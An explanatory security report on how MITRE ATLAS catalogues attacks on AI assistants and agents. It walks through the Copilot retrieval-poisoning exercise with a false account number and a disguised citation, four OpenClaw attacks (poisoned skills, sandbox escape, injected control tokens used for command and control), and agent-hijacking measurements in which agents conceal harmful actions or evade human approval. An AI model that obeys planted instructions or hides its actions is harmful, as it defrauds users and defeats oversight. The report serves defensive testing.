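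Testers can use AML.T0068 to report how an attacker hid text and from whom. MITRE's examples include tiny type, text in the background color, hidden web code, encoded text, and instructions in an image or a file's metadata. Schwartz (2024), in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, reports that Bargury could replace an account number with an HTML tag in an email, without using white text or a very small font. A scanner that checks only for those two tricks would miss this version. Software may easily detect text that a human reader cannot see, so a team should test people and filters separately.

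AML.T0067 covers manipulation of the parts of an answer that help a user decide whether to trust it, such as links, document details and suggested next steps. Its sub-technique on citations includes wrong citations, invented ones, and correct citations of data the attacker supplied. In the Copilot exercise, Bargury told Schwartz that the answer still pointed to valid information that the victim had created. That reference would have reassured a user who glanced at it. To test for this, a team has to check the retrieval records as well as the displayed answer, and compare the document Copilot cites with the one that supplied the answer.

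#### How well the entries fit other attacks

The entries closely describe the Copilot attack because they came from it. According to Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*, the company launched its own catalog, an extension of ATLAS, in October 2024. MITRE then added eight techniques and four sub-techniques from that catalog to ATLAS, and Zenity Labs announced the additions on March 20, 2025.

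Applying the entries to attacks on other products is a better check on them. MITRE has since used AML.T0066 and AML.T0070 to describe a test of Slack AI, the assistant in a workplace messaging service, that the security company PromptArmor published in August 2024. PromptArmor posted a message in a public channel, and Slack AI indexed it. When a user asked for a secret key kept in a private channel, Slack AI retrieved both the key and the planted message. It then followed the message's instructions and displayed a link with the key in its address, so a click would have sent the key to the attacker. The retrieval entries describe this attack well, although it was designed to steal data rather than plant a false fact.

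MITRE does not apply the entries consistently. In its case study of a hostile email that copies itself from one assistant to the next (AML.CS0024), the email also enters a retrieval database. MITRE files that step under AML.T0053, the entry on tools, so a team that collects examples by searching for AML.T0070 will miss this case.

### False facts and planted instructions

AML.T0070 covers documents that contain false information and documents that contain instructions. Zenity's email had both, so the exercise can't show how much each contributed. In an earlier test, published on August 3, 2024, five days before Bargury's talk, Zenity Labs used only a false fact.

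Zenity Labs' *RAG Poisoning* describes the test. An employee shared a file with a colleague in the same organization that named the wrong person as Microsoft's next chief executive. The colleague, who had not noticed the file, asked Copilot who the next chief executive would be and got the false name. The file contained no instructions for Copilot. Copilot also displayed the file as its source, with the employee as the author, and Zenity acknowledged that this might raise questions.

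In the notation F(p ‖ u ‖ r), where r is the retrieved material, this attack needs two things to happen. The search has to put the planted document d into r, and the model then has to give the attacker's answer a. If the model would not give that answer otherwise, the chance of success is

P(success) = P(d in r) × P(a | d in r).

A planted instruction mainly raises the second factor. In the chief executive test, the planted text probably had little competition from other files, since few company files would name a successor who had not been announced. But a user who asks for a supplier's account number may well have genuine invoices in the same inbox. To overcome such competition, the instructions in the Copilot exercise made Copilot disregard other sources. They also changed the citation that might have exposed the attacker.

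An attacker who adds instructions to a document gives defenders something to look for. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, released before the exercise, detects prompt injections. Schwartz reports that Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said it looks for signs of instructions in the user's input and in retrieved text. But a sentence that gives a wrong account number contains no instructions. Microsoft also offers a tool that detects unsupported answers, but a retrieved document does support a poisoned answer, so a check against the retrieved text alone would probably pass it.

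A team therefore needs to set up two tests.

| | False fact | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The user receives the false answer | The model carries out the instruction |
| What to vary | The wording of the question, and the number of genuine documents that contradict the planted one | The wording and hiding place of the instruction, the filters, and the tools the model can call |
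| Comparison | The same questions without the planted document, because models also make mistakes on their own | The same document without the instruction |
| Possible remedies | Limits on who can add documents, preference for authoritative sources, display of the author | Detection of instructions, limits on tools, confirmation of actions |

The two tests can use the same questions. Suppose a team asks an assistant 50 questions about payments. The assistant gives 1 false account number without any planted documents, 12 when planted documents contain false facts, and 35 when the same documents also contain instructions. A filter that removes only the instructions would still leave about 12 false answers. The assistant's owner would learn this only from the run with false facts alone.

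Since AML.T0070 doesn't distinguish the two kinds of poisoning, a report should describe what the planted document contained. It can also cite AML.T0051.001 if the document included an instruction. None of the 2023 entries fit the chief executive test, because it involved no injection. The older entry on poisoned training data (AML.T0020) doesn't fit either, since nobody trained a model on the file.

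D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalog of countermeasures, offers little help with remedies so far. It links attacks to defenses through the files, messages and other digital objects they involve, but its page for *RAG Poisoning* (AML.T0070) lists no such objects.

### What Microsoft changed

The public record does not identify a change that Microsoft made because of the bank details attack. In the statement that MITRE reproduces, Microsoft said it was investigating the reports and continuously improving its systems. Lazzaro reports that Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response told Wired the company was working with Bargury to address the weaknesses. MITRE notes no repairs in this case study, which it last revised in November 2025, though it does in others, such as the one on Google's Bard.

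Bargury told Schwartz that Zenity had found ten security mechanisms in Copilot that scanned its inputs, its outputs and many of the steps between. The attack worked despite them. Bargury also said he knew of no ready-made product that could detect hidden instructions of this kind.

Microsoft did repair some related weaknesses:

- Later in August 2024, Vumetric's *From Copilot to Copirate* (2024) reported that Microsoft had fixed flaws in Copilot that let attackers steal emails and other personal data. That attack also began with a prompt injection.
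- Zenity later built a customer service agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making such assistants, and used emails to make it send out private customer records. Microsoft quickly fixed the problem, but MITRE cautions that the fix stopped the prompts Zenity had used and that others might still work.
- In mid-2025 Microsoft repaired EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that exposed data through a prompt injection without any click by the user. *M365 Copilot Zero-Click Prompt Injection (EchoLeak)* warns that the same class of attack still works against other applications that use retrieval.

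All three repairs concern instructions that took data out of a system, so they are not evidence that Copilot would now reject a false account number in an email.

### What one demonstration can establish

The exercise shows that an outsider could change an answer about payments in a widely used commercial product by sending an email. MITRE requires this kind of evidence for its Demonstrated label, which its *Updates* (2025) introduced in September 2025. All six retrieval entries discussed above have that label. Of the nine numbers MITRE created for the case, only LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) is now labeled Realized.

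The exercise does not show how often the attack would work. Zenity developed its email by trial and error, and MITRE does not report how many versions failed, how many questions the researchers tried, or how much genuine mail competed with theirs. It also does not show that an employee would have paid, since MITRE describes that last step only as a possibility. Lazzaro calls the attacks proofs of concept and reports no evidence that hackers were widely using Copilot in these ways.

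The result also applies only to Copilot as it was in August 2024. Microsoft changes the service on its own servers, and customers see no version number, so nobody outside the company can rerun the test on the same system. The case is a good reason for a security team to test its own assistant for retrieval poisoning, but the team will have to measure the success rate itself.

### The case in defense training

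A year after the exercise, Mike Morris of Western Governors University presented it to a military audience at TechNet Augusta, a conference in Georgia organized by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. According to AFCEA's *TechNet 2025 Solutions Showcase* (2025), the event ran from August 18 to 21 and let companies respond to problems set by the Army Cyber Center of Excellence. In *Securing Our Sentinels*, Morris went through all 14 steps of MITRE's case study before turning to the Army's own workspace for language models. He was teaching the case and did not test an Army system.

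Two entries in Morris's version soon became outdated. Step 12 was labeled "LLM Plugin Compromise," a name MITRE dropped the following month. Step 7, the email, was labeled AML.T0049, Exploit Public-Facing Application. The current entry, AML.T0093, which MITRE created at the end of October 2025, describes the step better. AML.T0049 suggests a flaw in exposed software, but Zenity did not need one. The mail system delivered the message and Copilot indexed it, both as designed, so a team looking for a software flaw to patch at this step would have found none.

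Morris advised the audience to learn ATLAS and the OWASP lists, work through examples like this one to find possible routes of attack, and develop controls for them. Morris considered the supply chain the largest problem, along with attacks on models by vendors' employees and contractors. Morris also recommended keeping a human involved in critical systems. The Copilot attack already involved a human, the employee making the payment, and the false citation was meant to persuade that person. Human review would have stopped the fraud only if the employee had checked the account number against a source other than Copilot's answer, for example by calling the supplier on a known number.

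## The OpenClaw investigation and the entries on agents and their tools

The Copilot attack misused a single tool, a search function. Many agents can also send messages, run programs and save notes for later sessions, and an attacker can misuse each of these. In September 2025, MITRE worked with Zenity again to add entries for such attacks to ATLAS. In February 2026, MITRE applied the catalog to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their email, messages, files and command line.

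### The September 2025 entries

Version 5.0.0 of the ATLAS data contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies, according to MITRE. Zenity says 14 of the techniques and sub-techniques are its joint work with MITRE and come from Zenity's open-source catalog of attacks on agents.

| Number | Entry | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0080 | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Plants instructions in the agent's saved memory (.000) or in a continuing conversation (.001) |
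| AML.T0081 | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Changes the files that set the agent's prompt, tools, data sources or safety settings |
| AML.T0082 | RAG Credential Harvesting | Has the model retrieve passwords and keys from indexed documents |
| AML.T0083 | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Reads the keys that the agent uses for other services from its settings |
| AML.T0084 | Discover AI Agent Configuration | Learns the agent's data sources (.000), its tools (.001) and the events that start it (.002) |
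| AML.T0085 | Data from AI Services | Collects data through the agent's document store (.000) or its tools (.001) |
| AML.T0086 | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Sends data out through a tool that can write, such as email |

Memory poisoning outlasts the conversation in which it happens. An assistant with a memory feature saves facts about its user, such as a preferred format, in a database and adds them to later conversations. Because users change this memory by talking to the assistant, an injected instruction can change it too. A tester has to plant the instruction in one session and look for the effect in a new one. Thread poisoning lasts only as long as the conversation, but several people may share that conversation. MITRE gives the example of an agent in a Slack channel, where one person's message can affect how the agent later treats everyone else.

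A change to an agent's configuration can spread to every agent that uses the same file. It may also turn off the setting that makes an agent ask a person before doing something harmful.

The catalog has separate entries for stolen credentials depending on where the attacker finds them, which is useful because different people have to fix the problem. Whoever manages the documents deals with a password in an indexed document, while a key in a settings file falls to whoever deployed the agent. In November 2025 MITRE added a third entry (AML.T0098) for credentials that the agent reaches through its tools, for example in a code repository or someone's notes.

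AML.T0086 covers data theft through an action that looks normal. The attacker has the agent put private data into an email, a shared document or a customer record that the attacker can read. In the ChatGPT plugin leak, the data left when a browser loaded an image, so restrictions on loading images could block it. With AML.T0086, the data leaves through a tool the agent may need for its work.

The same release renamed LLM Plugin Compromise (AML.T0053) to AI Agent Tool Invocation. In most of these attacks the tool works as designed but the wrong person is directing it, whereas the old name suggested that somebody had broken into a plugin. MITRE notes that an agent may have tools its users cannot reach directly, so a user can gain access by getting the agent to call them. In July 2026 MITRE widened the entry to include links that make the operating system open another application. An agent can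 use such a link to trigger an action in an application it does not have as a tool, which may avoid the usual request for confirmation.

### What the maturity labels measure

MITRE introduced the maturity labels in version 5.0.0 to record the evidence behind each technique: research for Feasible, tests on realistic systems for Demonstrated, and real incidents for Realized. In the July 2026 data, 18 entries are Feasible, 92 Demonstrated and 68 Realized. The labels do not measure severity, and they are not always consistent. MITRE labels the destruction of data through an agent's tools (AML.T0101) as Realized but the general entry on calling an agent's tools (AML.T0053) as only Demonstrated, even though an attacker must call the tools to destroy data through them. A team that filters for only Realized techniques would therefore miss the general entry.

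### Four attacks on OpenClaw in ten days

MITRE (2026) released its OpenClaw investigation on February 9. It covers four cases from January 25 to February 3. MITRE calls them incidents, but security researchers carried out all four.

#### Exposed control interfaces

A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet (AML.CS0048). The researcher could use them to read the agent's configuration file, which held credentials for the applications connected to it. The researcher then used the chat window to have the agent run its skills (add-on packages of instructions and scripts) and gained root access, or full control, inside the container meant to isolate the agent from the rest of the computer.

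In this attack, the interface gave a stranger the owner's access, and the agent carried out requests its owner could make. The attacker did not need to hide instructions in a document. MITRE does not report how many of the exposed agents disclosed credentials.

#### A poisoned skill

OpenClaw users can download skills from a public registry called ClawdHub. Researchers published a skill there that contained a hidden malicious prompt (AML.CS0049). When the skill ran, the prompt caused code to run on the user's computer, which an attacker could have used to steal credentials or other data.

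The researchers also exploited flaws in the registry's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and its download count passed 4,000 within an hour. Because they were manipulating signs of trust, that count may not reliably reflect real users. The failures were that the registry's signs of popularity were easy to fake and that OpenClaw ran third-party skills with all of the agent's privileges.

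Criminals have since used this route. MITRE labels the publishing of poisoned agent tools (AML.T0115.002) as Realized and cites a report on skills that stole cryptocurrency.

#### One click to run code

In the third case (AML.CS0050), clicking a link to a malicious web page was enough to compromise the computer within milliseconds. The page used cross-site request forgery, in which a website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another service. Here that service was OpenClaw's gateway, the local program through which the user controls the agent. The gateway accepted the request, which came from the user's own browser.

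The attacker could then change the agent's configuration to turn off user confirmation, leave the sandbox (the restricted environment in which the agent ran commands) and run commands directly on the computer. The flaw, CVE-2026-25253, is a conventional software error, but its effect was much worse because the program was an agent with command-line access.

#### Command and control by injected text

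Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer put an indirect prompt injection on a web page (AML.CS0051). The text imitated OpenClaw's control tokens, the markers that separate the parts of a model's input. The model therefore treated the injected text as part of its control structure and called a tool that could run commands without restriction. Zenity had looked for similar markers in Copilot's prompt.

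The resulting script added instructions to the agent's future system prompts that let the attacker send new commands from a remote server, a channel security teams call command and control. An attacker normally needs to install malware to get such a channel, but here the agent itself served the same purpose. Three separate weaknesses made this possible: outside text could imitate the markers, the execution tool had no limits, and that tool could alter the material from which OpenClaw built its next system prompt.

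### The seven new techniques

MITRE reports that it discovered seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw, though it does not say which of the techniques in its report those are. The July 2026 data contains six entries that MITRE created on January 30, 2026, while it was investigating:

| Number | Entry | Tag | Counterpart in ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0011.002 | Poisoned AI Agent Tool | Agentic AI | None |
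| AML.T0011.003 | Malicious Link | Enterprise | T1204 |
| AML.T0105 | Escape to Host | Enterprise | T1611 |
| AML.T0106 | Exploitation for Credential Access | Enterprise | T1212 |
| AML.T0107 | Exploitation for Defense Evasion | Enterprise | T1211 |
| AML.T0108 | AI Agent, used for command and control | Agentic AI | None |

The ATLAS data lists T1211 as the counterpart of AML.T0106 too, but ATT&CK uses that number only for the evasion technique. The data also skips AML.T0104, which was probably the seventh entry and which MITRE may have merged into a later one.

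Four of the six techniques have counterparts in ATT&CK, so they were new to ATLAS but not to computer security. The report describes the techniques as already demonstrated or used elsewhere. Calling them "unique to OpenClaw" is therefore too strong. The new part is that old attacks, such as a forged browser request, now lead to a program that holds many credentials and can act on its own.

Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, says the investigation aimed to find chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on. MITRE combined the cases into one attack graph. The common techniques in it included direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. Testers could sensibly start with these, but four demonstrations on one product reflect what researchers chose to try and cannot establish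 which techniques attackers are most likely to use.

### The mitigations MITRE assigned

The report matches most of the techniques with countermeasures from ATLAS.

| Technique | Mitigations in the February 2026 report |
|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection | Guardrails; no tool calls based on untrusted data |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | Guardrails; logging; memory hardening; separation of the agent's components; limits on the agent's permissions |
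| Credential theft from tools or configuration | Limits on the permissions of the agent and its tools |
| Compromised AI software, including skills | Limits on tool permissions |
| Data from AI Services | Human approval of actions |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Human approval; guardrails; no tool calls based on untrusted data |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Human approval; guardrails; limits on tool permissions; no tool calls based on untrusted data |
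| Malicious Link | Still under investigation |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Still under investigation |
| Escape to Host | Still under investigation |

The three techniques without a mitigation make up the one-click attack, from the link to the changed settings to the escape from the sandbox. MITRE recommends human approval against three other techniques, but the one-click attacker could turn approval off by changing the configuration, so approval is only as secure as the configuration file. Without waiting for a catalog entry, a system's owner could keep the settings where neither the agent nor its tools can write. To guard against the link, the gateway could check which website a request came from. MITRE notes that an agent that skips this check will accept connections from any site.

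ATLAS also contains techniques for getting around two of the recommended controls. One of these controls stops an agent from calling certain tools during any conversation turn in which it has read untrusted text. An attacker can tell the agent to wait for the user's next request (AML.T0094, Delay Execution of LLM Instructions), when the control may no longer apply. A test that ends after one turn would show the control working even if the attack would have succeeded on the next turn.

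Human approval is vulnerable to AML.T0046, in which an attacker floods an agent with trivial actions that each need review, wasting the reviewers' time. MITRE labels this technique only Feasible, but a test could mix one harmful request into a long series of harmless ones and measure whether reviewers notice it.

#### When the tool itself is hostile

The poisoned skill differs from most attacks described so far because the attacker wrote the tool. MITRE gave this its own entry, AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110), in March 2026. At the end of July it divided the entry into three parts:

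- The attacker can poison the tool's description (.000). A model reads the descriptions of all its tools, so a hostile one can change how it uses a different tool, even if it never calls the hostile one.
- The code can do something extra (.001). An email tool might send each message correctly and also send a hidden copy to the attacker.
- The result can contain instructions (.002), mixed in with a genuine answer.

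Only the first and third depend on the model following hostile text, so guardrails and injection filters have nothing to detect in the second. Attackers have used the second kind in a public email tool that took copies of its users' messages. The tool connected to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking tools to models. Finding malicious code in a tool requires reading the code or watching what the tool sends over the network.

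MITRE uses another number, AML.T0099, for a legitimate tool that returns a poisoned document. The distinction matters in a test report because the two cases need different fixes. The owner should remove a malicious tool, but removing a legitimate one would leave the poisoned document in place, where other tools could retrieve it.

### Counting the entries for each kind of system

By July 2026 ATLAS had grown to 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. The techniques and sub-techniques total 178 entries, up from 112 in September 2025. Each entry has one or more tags for the kinds of system it applies to.

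| Tag | Entries with this tag | Entries with only this tag |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | 70 | 9 |
| Generative AI | 92 | 0 |
| Agentic AI | 119 | 27 |
| Enterprise | 61 | 49 |

These counts overlap because 93 entries have more than one tag. Every entry for generative AI also applies to agents, as expected, since an agent contains a language model and inherits its weaknesses. MITRE created all 27 agent-only entries except AML.T0053 in or after September 2025. It labels 8 of the 27 as Realized, 16 as Demonstrated and 3 as Feasible.

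Filtering by tag is a quick way to start a test plan, but it can hide important attacks. A team that selected only Agentic AI would miss Malicious Link and Escape to Host, which MITRE tags as Enterprise even though it used them to describe an attack on an agent. The team would also miss AML.T0091.001, which covers using stolen session cookies to enter agent control panels and read chat histories. That entry is tagged only Predictive AI, which looks like a mistake. A team testing an agent should therefore also select Enterprise and read through the remaining entries.

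### Monthly releases and emulation playbooks

MITRE updated ATLAS three times in 2024 and now updates it every month. The change came out of Secure AI, a project MITRE began in 2024 with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the defense contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits the project with helping to develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. The OpenClaw investigation was the project's first rapid response report, a format for analyzing new attacks without waiting for a regular update.

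Frequent releases help testers keep up, but they also make results harder to compare. Two teams could test an agent "against ATLAS" six months apart and work from noticeably different lists. A report should give the version of the ATLAS data along with the results. This is easy with newer versions, which MITRE names by year and month, such as 2026.07.

The project also produced playbooks for emulation, which means reproducing a known attack to see how a system responds. The first scenarios cover prompt injection against an organization's chatbot. The project wrote the supporting code for Ansible, a tool that sets up computers from written instructions. Testers can choose which model to attack, which should make it easier to repeat a test after a model changes.

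As of May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter said that a public release was planned for the code and new plugins for Caldera, MITRE's tool for imitating attackers. A chatbot scenario would cover the injection in the HiddenLayer case, but a team would still have to build its own tests for changed settings, poisoned skills and escape from a sandbox.

#### AI techniques in ATT&CK

ATT&CK, the older catalog, now includes some of the same material. Version 20, which MITRE released on October 13, 2026, added techniques that target AI, techniques that use it, and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help break into Mexican government infrastructure. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese account of the release, lists prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents among the new techniques.

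Many security teams plan their tests from ATT&CK and may never open ATLAS, so they are more likely to include these attacks now that ATT&CK lists them. ATLAS still explains how the attacks work in far more detail. The same attack may have a number in each catalog, and a report that gives both numbers will be easier for other teams to search.

### From a consumer agent to a defense network

MITRE investigated OpenClaw as people were using it on the open internet and did not test a defense system. A defense network differs in who can reach the agent, who can add tools to it and where it can send data. These differences would stop or at least change some of the four attacks.

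Exposed control interfaces are the least likely to carry over in the same form, because a scan of the public internet should not find an agent on a closed network. The agent could still be exposed to people already inside the network, so a tester could log in with an ordinary account and check whether that account can reach the agent's control panel or read its configuration file.

A defense organization can also ban skills that come from public registries and approve each tool itself. The attacker then has to get past the approval process, perhaps by first offering a harmless version and changing it later. ATLAS calls this an AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109). Approving a tool once would not prevent it, so testers should check whether an update can reach the agent without a new review.

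The one-click attack is harder to dismiss because the connection came from a browser on the user's own machine, and a network boundary only keeps outsiders from connecting directly. According to MITRE, this kind of attack can reach networks that are otherwise inaccessible. It requires a user who can open outside web pages and an agent that accepts connections from the local browser. Both conditions are plausible on an unclassified workstation, but users are much less likely to be able to open outside pages on a classified network with no path to the internet.

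That kind of isolation would also prevent the HiddenLayer agent from collecting commands from a remote server. But instructions in an imported document could still make the agent delete files or give false answers. On networks with internet access, blocking unknown servers may not be enough to stop remote commands. In June 2026 MITRE added a technique (AML.T0114) in which malware gets its commands through the website of a public AI assistant, so the traffic appears to go to a trusted service.

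Some of the weaknesses MITRE found in OpenClaw do not depend on the network it runs on. OpenClaw stored text from websites, users and skills in the same memory, with no record of how far to trust each item and no expiration date. The same agent read untrusted text and took privileged actions. An agent built this way would have the same weaknesses on a military network, and the harm they could cause there would depend on the permissions its designers gave it.

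Testing should also cover what happens after an attack succeeds. In October 2026 NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency published ten practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that the practices are voluntary and cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. A red team could test several of these practices together by planting a harmless instruction in an agent's memory and measuring how long the operators take to notice it, find every copy and restore the agent to a clean state.

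## The NIST agent hijacking test: how attack success is measured

An ATLAS entry records that an attack exists and how strong the evidence for it is, but not how often the attack works. A team has to run the attack many times to measure its success rate. That rate depends on the model, but also on who wrote the attacks, how many tries they had and what the testers counted as a success.

In January 2025, NIST's AI institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a test that makes these influences easy to see. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses "agent hijacking" to mean an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take a harmful action. The tested model and its scores are now out of date, but the methods still apply.

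### The AgentDojo environment

CAISI built its test on AgentDojo, an open-source environment from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings: Workspace (email, calendar and cloud files), Banking, Travel and Slack. The agent acts through tools that change the simulation's state, so a bank transfer moves simulated money.

Each test case pairs a user task with an injection task. The user might ask the agent to summarize unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader, while the attacker wants the calendar sent to an outside server. AgentDojo puts the attacker's text where a stranger's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email, and the agent finds it while doing the user's task. Afterward, a short program checks the simulation for whether, for example, the agent sent the email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026)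 notes that this is more dependable than using a language model as the judge.

AgentDojo also gives the agent each injection task directly, as if the user had asked for it, to check whether the agent can do it. An agent that can't do the task on request will also fail to do it when attacked. That failure shows a lack of skill and is not evidence that the agent is secure.

The original paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), lists 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, while the 2026 description gives more than 900 combinations of tasks. A test report should therefore state which version was used. *AgentDojo* also describes its attacks as relatively simple.

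### Known attacks and newly written ones

CAISI tested agents that ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. On AgentDojo's existing attacks, it was one of the most resistant models. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the scenarios and adding three kinds of attacker goal:

- For remote code execution, the agent had to download a program from an untrusted address and run it on a Linux system that stood in for the user's computer.
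- For database exfiltration, it had to send out user data in bulk, such as all of the user's cloud files.
- For automated phishing, it had to email everyone the user was due to meet, with a link that claimed to lead to meeting notes.

The agent frequently followed the malicious instructions in all three areas.

The strongest attack included with AgentDojo succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of Workspace tasks and measured them on held-out tasks, so an attack could not score well just by fitting the examples its writers had seen. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker can succeed without detailed knowledge of the target's environment.

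A developer who ran only the published attacks could have truthfully reported that the agent resisted almost 90 percent of them. For a defense system, the 81 percent attack success rate is the better guide, because a capable adversary will also write attacks for the model it faces.

CAISI then looked separately at five injection tasks. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The worst was a complete extortion scheme, in which the agent emailed out the user's five largest files, deleted the originals and sent the user a ransom note. The average success rate was 57 percent, but the individual rates differed widely, so an official who saw only the average could not tell which attacks were likely to succeed. Running a malicious script succeeded often and would make many other attacks possible. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often but would do far more harm than the email.

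### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Most attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. An attacker can send 100 emails at almost no cost, so an assistant that reads outside mail may be poorly protected even if its test report shows a low attack success rate.

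By the same reasoning, a test in which every attack fails can only put an upper limit on the success rate. Suppose a team makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. The team can therefore rule out success rates above about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, but not lower rates. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit. If one of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the upper limit would be about 1.6 percent.

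A system that blocked all 300 attacks in a test could still have a true attack success rate of 1 percent. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### When attempts are not independent

When CAISI tried each of the five attacks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached nearly 100 percent. Later success rates against Anthropic's models are also lower than they would be if attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards.

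| Test | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five tasks | 57% | 25 | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |

The likely reason is that the average combines scenarios with very different success rates. If an attack works 20 percent of the time in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine, the average is 2 percent, and the formula gives an 87 percent chance of success after 100 attempts. But the attacker would almost certainly succeed in the one weak scenario and never in the rest, so the measured rate would be 10 percent.

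Repeating the same text can also add very little information. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo at temperature zero, where a model always chooses the most likely next token. At this setting, repeating an identical attack will mostly produce the same result. A team that sends three attacks 100 times each has therefore run closer to three trials than 300, and it cannot claim the 1 percent limit.

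In both cases the formula overstates the attacker's chances. It understates them when attackers learn from their failures, because p rises as they rewrite the text. CAISI's jump from 11 to 81 percent came from this kind of rewriting. Defenders can also learn from failed attempts. David C, the technical director for platforms research at the UK's NCSC, expects that attackers will have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may give them away early. If operators notice and block the sender, all later attempts fail.

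A report should give the attack success rate measured after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, rather than calculate the later figures from the first. It should also state whether the testers could change the attack text between attempts.

### Public competitions

A competition with prize money attracts more attackers, and more varied ones, than a single team can supply. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Indirect injections worked 27.1 percent of the time and direct ones 5.7 percent. The gap was widest for attacks meant to make an agent take a prohibited action, where indirect injections worked 36.8 percent of the time and direct ones 4.2 percent. When the researchers reran a selection of the attacks, the success rate approached 100 percent for most models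 within 10 queries.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that Gray Swan held with AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Some agents called tools, some wrote code, and some operated a computer through its screen.

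An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer didn't reveal it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted message gets the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline without seeing anything odd. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model graded the concealment.

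Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues also counted the scenarios in which at least one attack worked. In the final results, this was all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 for Opus 4.5, so even the model with the lowest success rate was compromised in about a third of the scenarios. Successful attacks accumulated at a fairly steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

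Attacks that worked on a robust model usually worked on less robust ones too. Those that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model, while none of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. A red team with a small budget would benefit from starting with attacks that have worked on a robust model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that more capable models were not consistently more resistant to attack, so a buyer cannot infer resistance from a model's capability scores.

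#### The choice of denominator

Participants in Gray Swan's competition could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. The 8,648 successes were 3.2 percent of the 271,588 attempts and 12.8 percent of the 67,634 submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use attempts as the denominator.

The 2025 competition seems to have counted differently. Its 62,000 successes are about 3.4 percent of 1.8 million attempts, yet the overall rate in the paper is 12.7 percent. The apparent large improvement in security from that 12.7 percent to the 3.2 percent of 2026 could therefore come entirely from the difference in counting.

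The choice of attacks matters just as much. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5 percent of the competition's attempts, in 2.5 percent when the researchers ran a collection of previously successful attacks against all the models, and in 4.7 percent on the Gray Swan benchmark that The Decoder covered. The figures differ because the first includes many clumsy attempts by beginners, while the other two come from attacks already selected for strength.

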